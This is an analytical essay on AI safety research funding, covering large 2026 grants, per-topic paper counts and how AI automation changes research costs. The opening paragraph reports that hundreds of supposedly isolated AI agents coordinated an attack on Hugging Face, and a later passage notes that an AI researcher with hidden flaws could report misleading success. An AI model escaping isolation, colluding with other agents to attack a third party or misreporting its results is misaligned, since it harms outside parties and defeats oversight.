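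A small number of papers on a topic is stronger evidence of a gap when other evidence also suggests one. The best example in the table is the safety of interacting AI systems. It has 45 papers, and this summer hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be isolated coordinated an attack on Hugging Face. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and three other funders have since closed applications for a joint research call on the subject, worth up to $10 million. Individual awards can reach $1 million, so the call could fund as few as ten large projects or several dozen small ones. An extra team could well be valuable, although the funders had announced no winners by November.

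### What the largest grants show

Coefficient Giving's three best-known grants of 2026 went to Resolution ($160 million), Redwood Research (more than $70 million) and Epoch AI ($68 million). Together they total about $300 million, or 30% of the $1 billion the foundation expects to commit this year.

These grants show that some AI safety organisations can take large sums. Suppose, for illustration, that the Resolution grant lasts four years and that each person costs $300,000 a year, including computing power. The three organisations would then receive nearly $100 million a year, enough to pay for about 325 people, or almost a third of the number McAleese counted in the field in 2025.

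However, organisations can accept money much more easily than they can use it well. When it announced the grants, Coefficient Giving said it was especially proud of cases where its grantmakers had encouraged organisations to bring bigger plans. It also urges its strongest grantees to spend more on computing. That may be good advice, but it means the size of a request partly reflects the funder's encouragement. Epoch's new grant provides more than two and a half times the yearly average it received from the foundation over the previous four years. We can't tell from the grant alone whether Epoch had that much valuable work waiting.

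The foundation's published grants also suggest a shift towards larger grants. Its main AI fund lists 189 grants for 2025, averaging $1.7 million, and 75 so far for 2026, averaging $3.2 million. The true average for 2026 is probably higher, because the list omits the two largest grants.

Some of the new money will also pay for people who were already in the field. Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, has merged with Timaeus, an alignment research group. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that Timaeus started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four people whom Manifund had given money to distribute as they saw fit. Manifund presents the later $160 million as proof that its small grants can succeed.

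It is a good example of a small grant helping to create an organisation that could later use a large one. But the $160 million reflects a funder's confidence, and the research it pays for has barely begun. If Timaeus's researchers would have done much the same work without the merger, only the additional staff, computing and coordination count as new.

A large grant adds less to the field if the recipient hires from other AI safety groups than if it hires from outside the field. Outsiders could learn a lot from three figures that funders rarely publish: how many new staff came from outside AI safety, how much of each grant was unspent at the end of each year, and how the amount of useful research per person changed as the organisation grew.

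Redwood's grant covers two years and Epoch's three, so the renewal decisions will provide some evidence. A renewal at the same size would suggest that Coefficient Giving was satisfied with the results. The renewal would be stronger evidence if a second funder, with its own reviewers, paid a large share.

### Research that AI systems could do

The amount of undone work also depends on its cost, and AI may soon make some research much cheaper. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI systems working as researchers could mitigate all ten of the failures they targeted.

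That result is encouraging for problems that someone has already identified. Mitigating a failure means making it rarer or less serious, which may fall well short of removing it. A known failure also gives the AI something to measure. Much of the hardest work in AI safety comes earlier, when nobody knows which failure to look for, or later, when a fix passes every test and people still have to decide whether to trust it with a more capable model. If the AI doing the research has the flaw it is trying to fix, its report of success could be misleading.

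The count of conference papers is a small example of what language models can and can't yet do well. A model sorted nearly 56,000 papers, which would have taken a person about two and a half years of full-time work at an assumed five minutes per paper. BlueDot supported the project through grants of up to $20,000 each. The compilers also considered scoring how much each safety paper mattered for existential risk, but language models judged this poorly, and people sometimes disagreed about it too.

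Cheap AI labour could make human researchers more or less valuable, depending on how much of the work it takes over. In the invented example below, a researcher costs $200,000 a year, each project needs $100,000 of computing power, and AI help costs another $50,000 per project.

| | Researcher works alone | AI runs the experiments | AI does nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's time per project | 12 months | 4 months | About a week |
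| Projects per researcher each year | 1 | 3 | 50 |
| Total cost per project | $300,000 | $217,000 | $154,000 |
| Researchers needed to spend $30 million a year | 100 | 46 | 4 |
| Most that 100 researchers could spend in a year | $30 million | $65 million | $770 million |

If the budget were fixed at $30 million, AI would cut the number of researchers the field needed from 100 to 46, or even to four. The same budget would pay for more research, but only about twice as much in the last column, because computing would still cost money.

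If researchers are scarce and funders have plenty of money, which looks closer to AI safety's present position, the effect is the opposite. A hundred researchers could use more than twice as much money when AI runs their experiments, and about 25 times as much when it does nearly everything. Each researcher would direct more projects, so a shortage of staff would be less likely to limit the use of extra money for computing. Automation would raise the value of that money and of people who can choose good questions and catch bad answers. Someone whose main skill is running routine experiments would gain much less.

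How much AI helps safety research depends on whether researchers have enough good questions. If 100 researchers can think of only 500 worthwhile projects a year and AI could complete 5,000, most of its capacity would go unused or go to trivial work. Companies can also use the same AI to make their models more powerful, and safety research would then have to keep up with models that improve faster.

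Funders are already paying more for computing. Coefficient Giving has increased its budgets, and the data company Mercor has promised $5 million for safety research, including the fees researchers pay to use AI models. These funders may well be relieving a real shortage, but none has published a comparison of what a dollar achieves when spent on computing versus staff.

Falling costs are also a reason to delay some work. Suppose a study would cost $500,000 with human researchers today and $50,000 with AI in 2028 (invented figures). A donor who waits could fund ten such studies instead of one. Waiting makes no sense if the result will be needed before 2028, or if later research by AI will depend on it. Tests of whether a proposed fix works are a good example of work to do now, because people will need them before they can rely on fixes that AI systems produce in bulk.
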